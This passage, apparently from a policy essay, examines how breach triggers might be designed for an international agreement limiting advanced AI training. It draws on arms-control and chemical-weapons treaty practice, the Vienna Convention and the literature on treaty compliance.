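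More generally, if the uncertain zone extends *w* either side of 1, the state stops at 1 − *w* when the enforcement rate is above (1 + *w*)/3 and otherwise takes 2. Under a vaguer standard, a state that expects punishment takes less, but the rival must be more likely to enforce the standard to restrain the state at all. The state jumps from one extreme to the other because the model is linear. With diminishing gains, it might settle somewhere in between.

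Much therefore depends on whether a discretionary standard would be enforced as often as a fixed limit, and there are reasons to think it would not. A government that wants to avoid a confrontation can more easily dispute whether a breach was significant than dispute a numerical count. In 2003 inspectors got Iraq to destroy missiles that exceeded the range limit, while the Security Council never agreed that Iraq had committed a "further material breach", though the prospect of war accounts for much of that difference.

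Fixed limits can also be hard to enforce. If the rival thinks an excess of 0.2 is too small to fight over, and the state knows this, the effective limit is 1.2. The example also assumes that the state makes only one decision. A state using salami tactics makes many small ones, and the chance of punishment for each may be nearer 20 per cent than 90.

### Material breach in treaty law

When a treaty has no trigger of its own, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention supplies one. After a material breach of a two-party treaty, the injured party can terminate or suspend it, wholly or in part. If the treaty has more parties, the others can do this only by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party can suspend its own obligations if a material breach of that kind of treaty "radically changes the position of every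 party". Lawyers commonly cite disarmament treaties as the example.

Under Article 60, a breach short of outright repudiation is material if the provision violated is important enough, whatever the size of the violation. Read literally, this makes exceeding a limit of 100 missiles by one a material breach, just as exceeding it by 50 would be, while years of late paperwork may never be material. Article 60 is therefore strict, at least on paper, about small violations of important provisions, but it is vague about which provisions those are.

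The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets a slow procedure for suspending or terminating a treaty over a breach. The injured state must notify the other parties and wait three months, except in cases of special urgency. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. After 12 months without one, either side can request a conciliation commission, which has another 12 months from its formation to issue a non-binding report. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, 1,000 H100 chips could finish a forbidden training run in 12 days, well within the initial three-month wait.

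Suspension also suits AI agreements less well than missile treaties. While a treaty is suspended, its parties must not do anything that would obstruct its resumption. But a state would keep any model it trained during the suspension, so resuming the treaty could achieve little even if the suspension was lawful.

A treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, so negotiators can write a faster or more precise trigger.

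### Purpose and quantity in the Chemical Weapons Convention

A ban on only listed chemicals would be easy to evade, because a state could invent a new poison, or store the ingredients of an old one and claim they were for making ink. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 addresses this through its *general purpose criterion*. Under the definition published by the OPCW, which oversees the convention, any toxic chemical or ingredient is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

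The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The convention's lists of chemicals guide inspections but do not limit the ban, so a new poison is covered as soon as someone makes it as a weapon.

The second half of the definition matters because intent is hard to prove. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's chemical weapons authority, explains that the test of types and quantities protects against abuse of the test of intent. A laboratory with a few grams of nerve agent can plausibly say it is testing gas masks, but a government with 20 tonnes cannot. Inspectors can reach that conclusion without seeing the government's internal documents.

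The convention sets numerical limits alongside the general test. A plant that can make less than one tonne a year of the relevant chemicals does not count as a chemical weapons production facility. A plant that produces such a chemical as an unavoidable by-product is also exempt, provided the chemical makes up no more than 3 per cent of output and the plant is open to inspection. A state could stay just under the first limit by building a plant with a capacity of 900 kg a year. The plant would not fall under the rules for production facilities, but any poison made there for use as a weapon would still be illegal.

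This is a much better defence against threshold-hugging than a number alone, though it works partly because few legitimate businesses need tonnes of nerve agent. The test of types and quantities is less effective where lawful and unlawful uses need the same things in the same amounts. A data centre that serves millions of customers may look much like one that could train a forbidden model.

### Do breaches need punishing?

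Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, thought that most failures to comply with treaties are not deliberate. In their view, states usually fail to comply because the treaty is ambiguous, the government cannot carry it out, or social and economic conditions have changed in ways the government could not control. They therefore thought it was usually wrong to start by assuming, as this discussion has so far, that states calculate whether to cheat.

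They treated a tendency to comply as a working assumption and did not claim to have proved it. They argued that nobody can work out a general rate of compliance because nobody knows how to count instances of compliance. For example, Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia for years but invaded Iran and Kuwait. They supported the assumption by arguing that following an existing rule saves officials from recalculating the national interest every week. They added that governments spend months arguing internally before they sign, so the final text already reflects many of their interests.

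Once a treaty is in force, its opponents inside a government usually argue about what it means and rarely propose breaking it. The US Navy's case for its 36,000-ton aircraft carriers is an example, and much threshold-hugging may be too.

The Chayeses concluded that parties should aim for an acceptable overall level of compliance, not perfection. This favours a trigger with some discretion, since a strict one would treat a breach caused by confusion the same as a deliberate one. They also recognised that compliance may not be enough. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

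In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance with treaties was generally good, but they did not accept that this made punishment unnecessary. They compared treaties to school orchestras. If a district cancels most rehearsals, its orchestra may make no more mistakes than before, because the conductor has switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign. If most treaties require little that governments would not have done anyway, high compliance is weak evidence of how they would behave under a demanding one.

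They called this demand the *depth* of an agreement, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 per cent and can punish cheating by going back to them. The threat of two periods of punishment can support a cut of 5 per cent. Even a threat to abandon cooperation for ever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. These figures depend on the assumptions, but the general point that deeper cuts need harsher punishments to support them is convincing.

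Arms control gives the argument some support. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, write that some US-Soviet treaties largely ratified forces the two sides would probably have chosen anyway. The INF Treaty and the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons were much deeper, and both sides carried out large reductions. But Podvig and Woolf note that relations had improved before the negotiations succeeded. Better relations presumably made cheating less tempting, so these treaties do not show that rivals on bad terms could manage deep cuts without a threat of punishment.

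A ban on the most capable AI would require very large changes in behavior from the countries and companies closest to building it. Under a reciprocal pledge, the only punishment for a breach may be that the other side resumes development too. In the tariff example, the same punishment could support only limited restraint. Better drafting and technical help would still prevent some accidental breaches, which would be wasteful to punish. But these measures would do little to stop a government that thought a secret lead was worth having.

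### Objections to discretion

A discretionary standard can lead to false accusations. In the worked example, a state that takes 0.8 has a 30 per cent chance of being found in breach, although it is below the middle of the uncertain zone. A fixed limit avoids this only if monitors can measure accurately. Calfee and Craswell point to an earlier model in which the law is clear but courts make random errors in measuring conduct, which affects incentives in the same way as an unclear standard. A margin of error in measurement therefore makes a fixed limit work something like a standard, as it did in the test ban dispute.

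A government may want a breach finding for reasons of its own and use the breach as a pretext. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country, facing outwards. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began building one deep in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. It said the radar was for tracking objects in space and suggested a definition of "periphery" that suited its case. The United States accused it of a violation, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted it.

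The accusation was right, but it also gave President Reagan's administration an argument against critics of its missile defence programme. Podvig and Woolf observe that the radar had doubtful military value, and that the charge became public shortly after Reagan announced the programme, which the same treaty did not permit. A fixed limit would not stop a government from exploiting a real breach in this way, but it does require the accuser to identify something over the limit, which a general charge of bad faith does not.

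UNIDIR's *Disarmament and Arms Limitation Obligations* (1994) distinguishes a judgement of breach made by one party from one made through a common procedure. A party that judges alone can act quickly, but it tends to act alone and in its own interests. A common judgement binds all parties and can support a collective response, but the parties may deadlock before reaching a judgement. Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq left it unclear which method applied. The snapback provision in the Iran nuclear deal avoided deadlock by restoring UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A numerical trigger can also avoid deadlock, but only if the parties accept the measurement.

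*Unclear reassurance.* A threat to punish breaches works only if a state expects to be left alone when it complies. Suppose the state in the example suspects that its rival will declare a breach even if it takes only 0.5. If it puts the chance of that at 44 per cent, taking 0.5 yields 0.5 − 0.44 × 0.9 × 3, or about −0.7, the same as taking the full 2. Above 44 per cent, it does better by taking the full 2. Nvidia may have learned a similar lesson from the H20 letter.

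Clear terms can therefore be worth a concession. Baker and Raskolnikov note in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules in return for clarity. In the worked example, a state that faces firm enforcement would rather have a clear line at 0.6 than a standard centred on 1. This objection is harder to answer than the others, because fairer voting would not remove the uncertainty and better measurement would remove only part of it.

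### Safety buffers

Negotiators can set a limit well below the level that worries them, as the MIRI draft does. Threshold-hugging and small breaches then do less harm. In the worked example, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.8 makes the state stop at 0.8. But the state gives up more by complying, so the rival has to punish at least 40 per cent of breaches to deter it, instead of a third.

Moving an uncertain standard changes conduct less than moving a fixed limit does. Calfee and Craswell found that when penalties cover only the excess harm, conduct shifts in the same direction as the standard but generally by a smaller amount. If violators pay for all the harm and courts' errors cluster closely together, tightening the standard can even lead people who already exceed it to go further.

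A buffer is also politically hard to enforce, because a breach inside it is by design not dangerous and the rival has little reason to punish it. After a few unpunished breaches, the buffer is gone. It can help to set two thresholds, as the 1990 test ban protocol did, so that crossing the lower one brings closer monitoring and crossing the upper one is a breach. A state that stays just under the lower threshold is then still far from the upper one.

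### Cumulative triggers

Under international law, small acts can add up to one violation. The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) state that a breach through a series of acts occurs when the latest act, taken with the earlier ones, is enough to complete it. The breach then dates back to the first act, so the violator cannot easily claim that the early steps no longer matter. But this rule applies only to obligations that define the series as wrongful, so negotiators who want a limit on the total have to write it into the text.

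In the earlier example, state A is allowed 100 missiles but fields 102, then 105, then 109. If the treaty adds up the surplus at each annual count and sets the trigger at 10, A passes it in the third year, when the total reaches 16. B can then declare a breach without having to persuade anyone that 109 missiles are a crisis.

The total is itself a threshold that A could hug, by stopping at 9. That is tolerable if the total never resets, but if it resets every January, A can breach the limit by 9 each year.

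B also has to allow for monitoring errors. Suppose A has exactly 100 missiles and B's monthly counts are usually within three of that number. If B adds up only the excess in months when it counts more than 100, the errors alone add about 0.6 missiles a month to the total on average, and A appears to pass the trigger after about 17 months. To prevent this, B has to subtract the shortfall in months when it counts fewer than 100.

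### Anti-avoidance clauses

The general purpose criterion covers conduct that no list or number anticipated. The EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold works similarly, though designation imposes duties instead of declaring a breach. Such clauses bring back some of the uncertainty that a number removes. They are easier to accept when they refer to something outsiders can examine, like the types and quantities of chemicals, and when the accuser must produce the evidence. A clause that depends only on motive invites the arguments that a fixed limit was meant to prevent.

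### Graduated responses

GCSP's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007) says that no violation should be ignored but not all should be treated equally. In the worked example, this could mean replacing the flat penalty of 3 with a penalty of three times the state's excess over the line. The penalty for taking 1.1 is then 0.3, which the rival may be willing to impose, and the penalty for taking 2 is still 3. The state stops at 1 as long as the rival punishes more than a third of breaches, the same rate as under the flat penalty.

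The multiple has to make up for the breaches that go unpunished. If the rival responds to one breach in three, it must impose a penalty worth three times what the state gained from the excess. Calfee and Craswell show that this formula, one divided by the chance of punishment, is right for penalties that rise from zero at the limit but too high for penalties that start with a large jump. If a graduated penalty is set too low, a rich state may decide to exceed the limit and accept the penalty.

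Treaties already contain ladders of this sort. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* (Dorn and Scott, 2000) explains that the organisations set up under the chemical weapons and comprehensive test ban treaties can ask a state to put matters right by a deadline, and can also suspend its rights and privileges, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and refer the case to the UN. These steps leave room for judgement, and Dorn and Scott note that very few disarmament treaties prescribe specific penalties. Writing the first two or three steps into an agreement would help most, because governments find the smallest breaches easiest to overlook.

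### Independent technical findings

A treaty can have experts establish the facts, such as the range of a missile or the size of a training run, and leave governments to decide on the response. The members of the panel that examined Iraq's missiles agreed unanimously on the facts while their governments were quarrelling over how to respond.

Dorn and Scott argue that an impartial finding is always stronger than an accusation from an unfriendly country, particularly because suspected violators nearly always say they are complying. North Korea made excuses for refusing inspectors but never said it was ignoring the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board found North Korea in violation of its safeguards agreement in 1993, as it had found Iraq in 1991.

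Powerful states do not like giving up the power to decide whether a party is in breach. When governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States opposed letting the new organisation vote on whether a party was complying, and afterwards it maintained that the final decision belonged to each state. A body that reported only measurements, with their margins of error, might meet less resistance, but it would be less useful in disputes over the meaning of the text, such as the one at Krasnoyarsk, where the radar's existence was not in question.

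A clear finding does not guarantee a response either. In the mid-1980s the UN Secretary-General confirmed that Iraq had violated the ban on using chemical weapons, while the major powers were arming Iraq.
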